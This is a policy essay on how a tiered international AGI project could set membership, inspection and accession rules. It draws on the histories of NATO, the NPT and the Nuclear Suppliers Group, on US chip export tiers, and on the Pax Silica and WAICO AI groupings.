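NATO has strengthened its wording since the full-scale invasion. In 2023 it dropped the requirement for an action plan, and in 2024 it called Ukraine's path to membership "irreversible". It added that it could issue an invitation once members agreed and Ukraine met the conditions. According to Xinhua (2026), the secretary-general, Mark Rutte, repeated on 1 December 2026 that the path was irreversible and said the 32 members had not reached a consensus.

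The American position on Ukraine joining NATO has moved back and forth. President Trump said in August 2025 that Ukraine would not join. In October 2026, Meduza's *US peace plan would offer Ukraine EU membership in exchange for dropping* (2026) cited a report in The Economist that an American peace plan would have Ukraine abandon its NATO bid in return for EU membership. Three weeks later, Zelensky disclosed that American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the part of the Donbas it still holds if it joined NATO. *US floated idea of Ukraine ceding Donbas for NATO membership, Zelenskiy says* (Harmash, 2026) reports that this was the first time the talks had linked membership to territory.

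Zelensky did not accept the exchange. He wanted specifics first and said that any firm offer would have to go to the Ukrainian public (Percival, 2026, *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off*).

The United States could not deliver NATO membership for Ukraine by itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Jared Kushner floats Ukraine NATO membership if Kyiv cedes Donbas to Russia*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has told aides Ukraine will not join in his lifetime. President Macron of France said in November that it was time to discuss the subject. Germany and France both resisted in 2008 but now seem to disagree.

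American envoys have also suggested a guarantee modelled on Article 5, without membership. NV's *NATO allies conflicted over U.S. proposal on Ukraine security guarantees* (2026) relays a Politico report, citing six NATO diplomats, that European allies fear this could weaken Article 5. If Russia attacked Ukraine again and the response was weak, NATO members would have reason to doubt the promise that protects them. Washington has not explained how the guarantee would differ from membership, and some allies now think full membership would be safer because everyone knows what it requires.

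### Whether enlargement provoked Russia

Russia had formal ties to NATO without being a member. It joined the Partnership for Peace in June 1994, and its soldiers served alongside NATO's in Bosnia. In 1997 NATO and Russia set up a Permanent Joint Council, which they replaced in 2002 with a NATO-Russia Council where Russia sat as an equal with each member. Russia could speak in these bodies, but could not stop NATO from admitting anyone or from using force elsewhere. It walked out of the first council in March 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Poland, Hungary and Czechia had joined NATO 12 days earlier, which makes it hard to separate the effects of enlargement from those of the bombing.

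On one account, NATO enlargement turned Russia from a possible partner into an enemy. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, warned in 1997 that enlargement would inflame Russian nationalism and damage Russian democracy. William Burns, then the US ambassador in Moscow, told Washington shortly before the Bucharest summit that Russians well beyond Putin's circle saw Ukrainian membership as a direct challenge. The political scientist John Mearsheimer has argued since 2014 that any great power would react badly to a rival alliance on its border, and that Western governments should have expected Russia to do so.

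On the other account, Russia's aims and domestic politics drove the break. Michael McFaul, who later became the American ambassador to Russia, points out that relations were fairly good from 2009 to 2011, after several rounds of enlargement, and worsened when large protests in Moscow threatened Putin's rule. The crisis that led to the seizure of Crimea began over a trade and political agreement with the European Union, not over NATO. In 2021 Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, a claim that has nothing to do with an alliance's membership rules.

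Russia's reaction to Finland's entry is hard to explain on the first account. Finland roughly doubled the length of NATO's land border with Russia, yet Putin had said that Finnish and Swedish membership posed no direct threat, and Russia moved troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine. Mearsheimer's side can correctly answer that Ukraine matters far more to Russia, but then the explanation depends at least partly on what Russia wants from Ukraine, rather than on enlargement in general.

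Enlargement probably hardened Russian opinion, and it gave Putin an argument that many Russians accepted. It explains the 2022 invasion less well, because Ukraine had no prospect of joining soon, although American and British training and weapons had brought it closer to NATO in practice. A designer does not have to settle how much enlargement contributed to the invasion. Whether the promise provoked Russia or failed to deter it from taking what it already wanted, the applicants needed protection that they did not have.

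### Rules for an AGI project

NATO's leaders at Bucharest promised something that several of their governments did not intend to deliver. The Compact's core could avoid this by writing the conditions for associates into the founding treaty, so that the five legislatures approve them in advance. A state that later met the conditions would not need five new votes. No legislature is likely to approve future core members in advance, so the charter should promise candidates for the core only a fair review by the ladder's one-year deadline. This would sound much less generous than the Bucharest promise, but candidates could believe it. That matters because the EU's candidates reformed less once they stopped believing the EU's promise.

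The promise also needs dates, like the deadlines on the Compact's ladder. Nobody can prove that NATO has broken the Bucharest promise, even after 18 years, because the alliance never set a date. Setting dates lets a hostile neighbour know how long it has left to interfere, but delay is probably worse. If an applicant faces a 5 per cent chance of attack in each year it waits, its risk is under 5 per cent over Finland's 11 months, 23 per cent over a five-year action plan and 66 per cent over North Macedonia's 21 years.

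An applicant to the Compact would probably face more danger from sabotage and economic pressure than from invasion. It would have stopped any frontier training and told inspectors where its data centres are, which would be useful to an attacker. A rival could hack those sites or stop selling the country the minerals and equipment it needs, or threaten to do so until the country withdrew its application.

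The Compact should therefore start an applicant's obligations and its protection on the same day. The inspectorate would keep the exact addresses of declared sites secret, even from most members, and the core would help defend those sites against cyberattacks. The core could also promise to replace any computing power the applicant loses in an attack, within 30 days, by giving it free remote access to the core's machines. Promises this specific are easier to keep than a general guarantee of security, and breaking one would do less damage to the credibility of members' promises to one another.

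Protection can make an applicant reckless. An inquiry commissioned by the EU found that the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia began with a Georgian attack on the town of Tskhinvali, after a long period of Russian provocation. Some observers think Georgia's leaders overestimated the support they would get from the United States. The Compact's protection should cover only data centres and essential services that use the project's models, and it should lapse if the applicant attacks first.

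Entry conditions should also depend on the applicant's own conduct rather than on what others do to it. If an unresolved cyber conflict counted against an applicant, a rival could keep the applicant out by continuing to attack it, much as Russia could keep an applicant out of NATO by occupying some of its land.

The founders also have to decide whether their main rival can ever qualify. Russia is partly in Europe, so Article 10 did not exclude it, but NATO never set out a path for it to join. George Robertson, a former secretary-general, recalled that Putin asked early on when NATO would invite Russia. Robertson answered that countries apply to join, and Putin replied that Russia would not stand in line with countries that did not matter.

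A rival that had to stop training frontier models would want to know what it would get in return. The Compact could state that the conditions for the outer tier and for associates apply to China as they do to anyone else. If the core states would never give China the weights, they should say so at the start. Vagueness might keep China cooperating for longer. Hope of a larger role may have helped keep Russia cooperating in the 1990s, and a flat refusal could have ended that sooner. But Chinese officials would probably guess the answer anyway.

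## Keeping tiers from becoming permanent, and what the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is much clearer than NATO about which states can never reach its upper tier. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that deadline, China by only 26 months. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's place, but no other state can qualify, however it behaves.

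Choosing a past date helped because several governments might have hurried to test a bomb before a future one. But the five nuclear-weapon states can keep the rule for as long as they like, because any one of them can block an amendment.

### What each tier promised

Under Article II, the other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members that can help them develop it to do so. Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which were once proposed for digging canals but are no longer wanted. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though in practice this duty falls mainly on the five nuclear-weapon states. O'Keefe's "Chips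 for Peace" proposes a similar exchange of restraint for benefits.

The promises differ greatly in precision. Article III gives a state 18 months from the start of talks to bring an inspection agreement into force. Article VI has no deadline, no inspectors and no penalty.

| Position | States | What the IAEA may inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon states | US, Russia, Britain, France, China | Civilian sites that each state offers |
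| Other members | About 185 | All their nuclear material |
| Nuclear-armed states that never joined | India, Pakistan and, though it does not admit having weapons, Israel | Facilities named in separate agreements |
| Announced its withdrawal | North Korea | Nothing since 2009 |

The treaty's lower tier, the non-nuclear states, has mostly met its obligations on paper. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2024) counts only four of these states without a full inspection agreement in force.

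### Who joined, who stayed out and who left

About 190 states have joined the NPT. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. The treaty is only partly responsible, since many countries never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Its inspection agreement took effect that September, although its president did not reveal the bombs until 1993. The treaty probably did not cause the decision to disarm. The wars on South Africa's borders and white rule were both ending. But the treaty gave the country a recognised way to rejoin international nuclear trade.

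Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined the treaty and gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but broke that promise in 2014. A government deciding whether to give up an AI programme will probably be influenced more by Ukraine's experience than by South Africa's.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. Inspectors soon suspected that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it owed only the remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. The other members have never agreed on whether it legally left.

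North Korea had the benefits of membership for years before it accepted inspection, and it kept its reactor and plutonium when it withdrew. A state that leaves the Compact should therefore remain under inspection for as long as it has chips the project supplied.

### Disarmament without a deadline

The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000. Most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from deals between Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to tell how much Article VI contributed.

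The recent trend is worse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. India Gazette's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) cites an estimate by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, that China has 620 warheads, nearly twice SIPRI's figure for 2020. The Economist's *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* (2026) calls President Trump's hopes of progress at a November summit in Shenzhen delusional.

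The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, tried to enforce the duty to disarm. In 2014 it sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016 without deciding whether the countries had broken that duty. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

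### How the lower tier lost its leverage

The NPT originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Some non-nuclear states wanted renewable periods, so that the five nuclear-weapon states would have to show progress on disarmament each time. The United States and its allies wanted a permanent treaty and got one, without a vote. In exchange, members agreed to strengthen the five-yearly reviews, complete a nuclear test ban by 1996, and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test-ban treaty opened for signature on time but has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been established.

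The non-nuclear states had little bargaining power in 1995. They could end the five nuclear-weapon states' privileges only by refusing to renew the whole treaty, which would also have freed their neighbours to build bombs.

In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty, in force since 2021, that bans nuclear weapons for all its members. The ban was partly a protest against the NPT's inequality, but its supporters stayed in the NPT and no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT have therefore been able to ignore it with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

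The NPT's reviews have not given the lower tier much influence either. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a main obstacle was a line declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

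Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti. The ministry had little reason to, since a nuclear-weapon state loses nothing when a review fails.

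### Iran's argument for leaving

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel, which is outside the treaty, began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. It has since let them visit some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones.

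In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts that the Council will not act, because Russia and China oppose the decision and each has a veto. Iran's president says the country would accept inspection as part of a wider agreement.

Iranian politicians are considering withdrawing from the NPT. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that the country's top security official said the decision depends on how the United States acts. On 23 November the foreign ministry said Iran was still a member and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

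An Iranian spokesman told Sputnik's Persian service in October that Iran had met all its obligations and been attacked anyway. The claim of full compliance is not credible, given the board's findings and Iran's long failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. But the attack should still worry anyone who designs an inspection system, because states will open fewer sites to inspectors if they think doing so makes those sites easier to bomb.

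### India's refusal and its reward

India fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The NPT then recognised China as a nuclear power, while India could join only by agreeing never to acquire nuclear weapons. Indian diplomats had wanted the existing powers to accept limits too, and objected that the treaty restrained only the countries without weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid".

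The principle was probably not India's only motive. India also wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. In 1996 it refused to sign the test ban, even though the ban applies the same rule to every country, and complained that it had no timetable for disarmament. Unequal tiers explain the other holdouts less well. Pakistan was mainly concerned about India, and Israel has relied on secrecy rather than arguments about fairness.

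India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets common rules for nuclear trade. From 1992, those rules barred most sales to countries, including India, that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

In 2008 the NSG exempted India. The United States had pressed for the exemption because it wanted a stronger partner in Asia and a market for its reactors. India kept its bombs and military reactors, but agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, continue its pause in nuclear testing and avoid spreading the most sensitive technology.

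*NSG Membership* (Goldschmidt, 2011) argues that India's exemption damaged the credibility of the whole system. Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspections department, notes that the related American agreement gave India fuel supply guarantees that no non-nuclear member had ever received, even though those members had given up weapons partly to obtain civil nuclear technology. In Goldschmidt's view, India should have received less help than those members and accepted at least the obligations of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

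The exemption rewarded India for holding out, but only after 34 years of restricted access to foreign uranium and reactors, which few governments would want to endure. No NPT member has left the treaty to seek the same deal, and the exemption put more reactors under inspection. Still, India ended up with both nuclear weapons and nuclear trade, and a country like Brazil, which gave up its own programme, could reasonably feel cheated.

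India then applied to join the NSG itself in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. The group decides by consensus, so China has been able to block India, arguing that members must first agree on criteria for all states outside the NPT. China is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it tested a weapon before the cutoff date, which India missed. India was still seeking support in June 2026, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach", according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

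### Criteria for states outside the treaty

Goldschmidt's solution was to set 14 conditions for any state outside the NPT that wanted to join the NSG. The state would have to:

- accept the duties of the five, including the duty to negotiate disarmament;
- open all new nuclear facilities outside its existing military sites to possible inspection;
- export nuclear goods only to countries under full inspection;
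- stop testing, and ratify the test ban on the understanding that this takes effect once the United States and China ratify too.

The remaining conditions mostly concern export laws, nuclear security and treaties against terrorism. The condition on testing is clever because it does not require India to act before other states. Goldschmidt admits that existing members might not meet every condition, but considers the list legitimate because applicants would be excused from full inspection.

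India has since met some of these conditions. It brought an additional inspection agreement into force in 2014 and joined the main group controlling missile exports in 2016, but it has not signed the test ban.

In late 2016 Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, circulated a shorter list of nine commitments. One would have stopped a new member from blocking another applicant outside the NPT, so India could not have shut Pakistan out. Critics thought the commitments were too easy to meet, since India could claim to meet most of them already. The NSG has adopted neither list. Criteria are much harder to agree on once everyone knows which country they will admit, so the Compact should write its criteria for late developers before any such developer appears.

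### Why states join

Many scholars attribute NPT membership to American pressure. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975 while under pressure from the United States and from Canada, which was selling it a reactor.

Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, finds that this explanation accounts poorly for how membership changed over time. States were more likely to join when the system looked effective, judged by how many others had joined, the strength of its inspections, how well members enforced the rules and whether states had cooperated before. Governments hesitate to give up weapons unless they expect others to do the same. Kaplow supports this with membership data and archival studies of Australia, which ratified about three years after signing, and Switzerland, which took about seven.

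The two explanations overlap. American pressure helped to bring in members and punish cheats, which made the system look more effective to everyone else. The number of members can also mislead, because anything that persuades many states to join at once will make them seem to be following one another. And most states that joined had no serious weapons programme, so the data may be a poor guide to the few that did. Kaplow's account is still more useful to a designer, because the Compact's core might be unable to press China into joining, but it can publish inspection results and treat violators alike.

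Kaplow also disputes Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's view that a larger membership leads to weaker commitments. If each new member reassures the next, the Compact should fill its outer tier quickly, even while its core stays small.

### Who counts as a core state

The Compact's charter should test founders and newcomers alike on whether they can guard the weights and stop an unsafe release. It should not name the five core states or define them as those that had built a frontier model by a certain date. A test based on what a state has built on its own would encourage the programmes that the project is meant to prevent.

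Forethought's plan implicitly sets a cutoff date, because only the nine original signatories can ever have the founders' vote. After a set period, such as ten years, that vote could go to every government that meets a published standard for funding, inspection and security.

Tiers also become permanent when the upper tier controls the amendment procedure. Four of the five core states, together with two-thirds of the associates, should be able to change the membership rules, so that no single core state has the veto that each of the five nuclear-weapon states has over amendments to the NPT.

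### Reviews that have consequences

An NPT review can fail without changing anyone's rights. The Compact could review the core every three years and set a consequence for each outcome. The inspectorate would first report whether the core had kept its main promises on access, income, safety and admissions. The 92 states in the outer three tiers would then vote.

If the core had kept its promises, its special voting rights would continue unless 62 of the 92 objected. If it had broken them, those rights would lapse unless 62 voted to renew them, and associates would gain a vote on future training runs. The default matters because some associates would vote against the core however well it behaved, since they would gain power if its rights lapsed.

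The inspections and the limit on outside training would continue whether or not the privileges were renewed. The outer states could therefore end the privileges without losing the restraint, an option non-nuclear states lacked in 1995. The core might object that 12 more voters would slow it down, but it could avoid the delay by keeping its promises. Regional disputes should go to a separate meeting, as Goodman's argument suggests, so that two hostile governments cannot take up all the review's time.

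### A price for broken promises

The five nuclear-weapon states are also the Security Council's permanent members, and each can veto action against itself. The Compact's penalties should therefore take effect without the core's agreement. Associates could already refuse to decrypt a new model after a safety breach. If the core broke its promises about benefits, it could lose a deposit it had paid into an account held by a neutral body outside its territory.

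Suppose the core owes the outer states $12 billion a year. If the core withheld the money, or cut off access for a reason not listed in the charter, the neutral body would pay them $1 billion a month from a $12 billion deposit. The core would have to refill the deposit before using its next model. The payments would give states time and money to replace a hospital's lost AI service, but would not restore the service in the meantime.

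Attacking an inspected data centre should also carry a penalty, whoever does it. A core state that attacks a site whose owner is admitting inspectors should lose its votes until it has paid for the damage. This would not stop a government determined to attack, but it would give other members less reason to conclude that cooperation had made them a target.

### A way in for late developers

Some states will build frontier systems before they join. The Compact should distinguish a state that never signed, as India did not sign the NPT, from one that joined, took the benefits and broke its promise. Either could enter the outer tier after declaring its systems, stopping its frontier training runs and admitting inspectors. A state that broke its promise should spend longer under inspection before it receives any income or chips.

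Neither should get better terms than a state that had cooperated all along. Suppose cooperation earns a country $2 billion a year, or $30 billion over 15 years. Another country defies the limit for five years and builds a system worth $8 billion to it. If it then joins on ordinary terms, it receives $20 billion over the remaining ten years, for a total of $28 billion, which is less than it would have earned by cooperating from the start. If the core instead offers it $3 billion a year to stop, its total rises to $38 billion, and every other government will see that defiance earned more than cooperation.

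The core could prevent this with a rule like the WTO's on tariffs, under which any better terms offered to one state go to all. The country that cooperated would then also receive $3 billion a year for the last ten years and end up with $40 billion. Defiance would again be the worse choice, unless a country valued its own system at much more than $8 billion.

Such a rule would have made the India exemption far more expensive, because suppliers would have had to offer the same fuel guarantees to every non-nuclear member of the NPT. The rule might also stop the core from buying off a dangerous rival, so the charter could allow an exception if two-thirds of the states in good standing approved it. Those states should decide because the exception would devalue their restraint.

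## Testing whether outsiders are drawn in or shut out

A country that could build frontier AI will look at more than money when it chooses between joining the Compact and defying it. Tiered membership can persuade such an outsider to hold back only if five premises are all true of it:

1. It values the offer more than what it has to give up.
2. It believes that it will get in if it meets the conditions and stay out if it doesn't.
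3. It can prove that it has met them.
4. It has no better alternative.
5. It will get in before the core has taken the decisions it cares about.

If each of the five premises has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding for a given country, the chance that all five hold is only 33 per cent. In practice the chances are linked, because a government that trusts the core will probably value its offer more. Even so, a design can fail because one premise is false.

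### What the offer is worth, and to whom

Many governments could never afford a frontier training run, so even a modest offer should be worth more to them than what they give up by promising not to attempt one. But their restraint adds little to anyone's safety.

China would want far more, and countries in between are harder to judge. France has joined EFAI partly to depend less on American and Chinese providers. Cheap access to the Compact's models would not reduce that dependence, and France might want an associate's chips and a guaranteed supply before it gave anything up.

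The offer therefore appeals most to the countries whose restraint matters least. The core could correct this by offering more to countries with more to lose, but doing so would risk rewarding defiance.

### Whether compliance leads to entry

A government has to believe that complying will help its accession. North Macedonia's reforms slowed after Greece blocked its EU accession talks. Automatic entry to the Compact's outer tier avoids this problem, but a country that only wants the weights may never get them.

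The threat of exclusion also has to be believable. India gained access to nuclear trade without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and another large country might expect a similar exception from the Compact.

Proving compliance is easy for some countries and impossible for others. A 100-day run at Forethought's limit needs around 290 megawatts with H100-class chips, so a country that generates less power than that in total could not be doing one. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden site in China, though years of clean inspections would make the core less suspicious. The core should state in advance how much doubt it will accept. Otherwise, any member that wants to keep China out could use whatever doubt remains as a reason.

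Instead of joining, an outsider can build its own system, buy access on the open market, or do neither and still benefit from the lower risk that other states' restraint brings. A rival power may also make it a competing offer, and a country with two offers will expect better terms from both.

### Whether entry comes in time

Accession is usually slow. Candidates that followed NATO's action plans needed about five years or more, and China's entry to the WTO took 15 years. AI is moving much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best public models had reached up to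 27 hours.

The table applies that rate to the Compact's ladder, assuming members take all the time allowed at each step. The last column shows the results if progress slowed to one doubling a year.

| Wait | Doublings at METR's rate | Growth in task length | Growth at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, to good standing | 2 | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 22 months, to candidate observer | 6 | 70 times | 4 times |
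| 46 months, to associate | 13 | 7,000 times | 14 times |
| 5 years, as with a NATO action plan | 17 | 100,000 times | 32 times |
| 15 years, as with China and the WTO | 50 | Too large to mean anything | 33,000 times |

Seventeen doublings from 27 hours would give tasks that take a person more than a thousand years. METR's method could not measure tasks that long, and the trend could break, so the larger numbers are not reliable forecasts. But even at one doubling a year, models would go from 27 hours to about five months of skilled work during a candidate's five-year accession. By then the core might have decided how to use AGI, who controls it and who gets the income.

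Delay weakens a candidate's incentive to comply as well as its influence. In the example of the EU candidate, complying was worth 80 to the government and required it to give up 40. If membership had lost half its value by the time the candidate entered, complying would be worth only 40, and the government would have no reason to do it.

Fast progress helps the core in one way, by making access to the Compact's models more valuable each month to a country several years behind the frontier, which has little hope of catching up alone. It has the opposite effect on a country only a few months behind, which might win the race outright with a short sprint.

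The Compact's own accession process is too slow by this test. A state that mainly wants API access and income can tolerate a wait of seven months, but nearly four years is too long for one that wants to influence how the core tests its models. The Compact could count inspections carried out before a state applied, require six clean months instead of twelve, and decide on associates within six months of candidacy. A state would then become an associate in less than two years, though at METR's rate the length of tasks AI can complete would still double six times in that period.

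Shorter deadlines will not be enough, so the core should also postpone the permanent division of shares, the permanent voting rules and the choice of who controls AGI. It probably cannot postpone a training run to wait for a candidate, because a rival might use the delay to catch up. Every state that has stopped its frontier runs should have a vote on the postponed decisions from the day it passes inspection, whichever tier it has reached. This right would fit naturally in Forethought's draft, which requires permanent arrangements by a fixed date.

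### The American chip tiers

The United States briefly tried sorting most of the world into tiers. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights that the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. A small group of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, already could not buy the chips. All other countries were in a large middle group.

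A company in a middle-group country could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Each country in the group could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. A country that put 50,000 in one data centre would need about 19 months to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. American cloud companies with trusted status could exceed the country caps but place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

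A government could therefore bargain for more chips, but the rule contained no stated way to join the top group. India and Israel complained about their exclusion. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were also in the middle group, although the Carnegie Endowment saw little risk of chips being smuggled out of them.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main provisions took effect. Friendly governments clearly disliked being ranked, but they never had the chance to tighten their security to get more chips, so the episode cannot show whether they would have.

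To preserve American bargaining power, the Carnegie Endowment recommended that any replacement tell governments they could move up a tier but not specify exactly which reforms would earn a promotion. That might suit a government negotiating with one country at a time, but it is a poor way to get reforms from many, because a minister who doesn't know which law would earn a promotion has a weak argument for passing any of them.

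### Pax Silica's growth

Pax Silica began seven months after the United States withdrew the chip tiers. Its seven original signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed its separate statement on AI opportunity.

On 15 November, a smaller group of ten countries also endorsed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI, Bureaucracy Times reports. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The ten were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

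This is fairly encouraging for a tiered design. Three latecomers reached what looks like an inner group within a year, and India and Israel, which had complained about their place in the chip tiers, are now both in that group. However, the three latecomers may have moved up because of what they could offer, not because they met a condition. The State Department wants sovereign wealth funds to invest alongside a planned Pax Silica fund, and Qatar and the Emirates have very large ones. India has an enormous market. A poorer country could not match these advantages, even with excellent export controls.

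The European Union joined in June but is not among the ten, and it is not relying on the group alone. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty" and notes that it came shortly after the Commission adopted a package to strengthen Europe's chip supply. A member of the Compact might similarly accept the benefits of membership while preparing to manage without them.

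Pax Silica's growth is weak evidence that membership tiers can persuade governments to limit AI development, because signatories do not have to stop training AI models. It is also too early to know what they will receive. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into the fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Governments may have joined because signing required little of them and staying out looked risky.

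### WAICO's open door

China's organisation asks for even less. When China proposed WAICO in July 2025, a foreign ministry official said any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Just before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other bodies, laws and declarations on AI. Most of these researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

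Guey and colleagues scored each initiative on how much it emphasised sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative combined a clearly positive score with membership open to every state and no test of political values. They describe this combination as a wager that many countries will prefer an organisation whose only membership requirement is sovereignty. UN bodies are equally open but give more weight to human rights.

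Guey and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They judged WAICO by its founding statements but several other bodies by negotiated legal texts, and an organisation's promises are usually broader than its rules. WAICO also scored only one out of five for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership, though it would score higher now that it has a signed agreement.

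The World AI Cooperation Organization grew quickly at first. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (National Business Daily, 2026) names another eight countries that signed two weeks later, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. By 9 November there were 38 founding members. Xinhua reported that China had just become the first to ratify and that its foreign ministry had invited more countries to join. Serbia and Georgia are both candidates for EU membership, so waiting to join one organisation does not stop a country from joining another.

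The terms for later applicants are less clear. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Chinese news summary, lists membership and decision procedures among the agreement's subjects without explaining either. It does report assurances that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" limits on its own AI development. The first assurance implies that WAICO would allow a member to join Pax Silica as well.

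In return, members can expect training, joint research, technical cooperation and help matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective. These are only aims so far, and it is not yet clear who will pay for them.

WAICO shows that open membership attracts governments when joining requires little of them. It does not show that they would give up frontier training, because members don't have to. WAICO could still make the Compact's task harder, since a country that dislikes inspections could get some training and technology through WAICO and keep its programme. The Compact would have to offer better benefits than WAICO, and withdraw them from any state that broke the limit.

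### Cooperation without membership

China and the United States have begun to cooperate on AI safety, although neither group includes both countries. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

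The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and disagreed about what should come next. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

A channel like this avoids most of the problems of membership. Neither country had to apply to the other, accept a lower tier or wait for a vote, so they could agree on it while still competing. If one country's model began attacking foreign hospitals by mistake, a quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation.

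But the channel does not oblige either government to train smaller models or admit inspectors. It may be a useful first step with a rival that would refuse the Compact's outer tier. The core could offer China an incident channel at once, then matching inspections, and leave membership for later. If these steps kept both sides within the same limits, China might never need to join.

### Signs to look for

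The first few years of a real project would be better evidence than any of these groups. Founders should decide beforehand what they would count as success, because they could cite a growing list of signatories for almost any project.

| Sign | What to count | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Costly steps before entry | Laws passed, sites opened and training runs stopped before a state receives anything | The government may have planned them anyway |
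| Promotions between tiers | States that moved up, how long each took and which condition it met | The core may have promoted an ally it already wanted |
| Abandoned projects | Frontier programmes that had money, chips and staff when they stopped | Some would have failed without the Compact |
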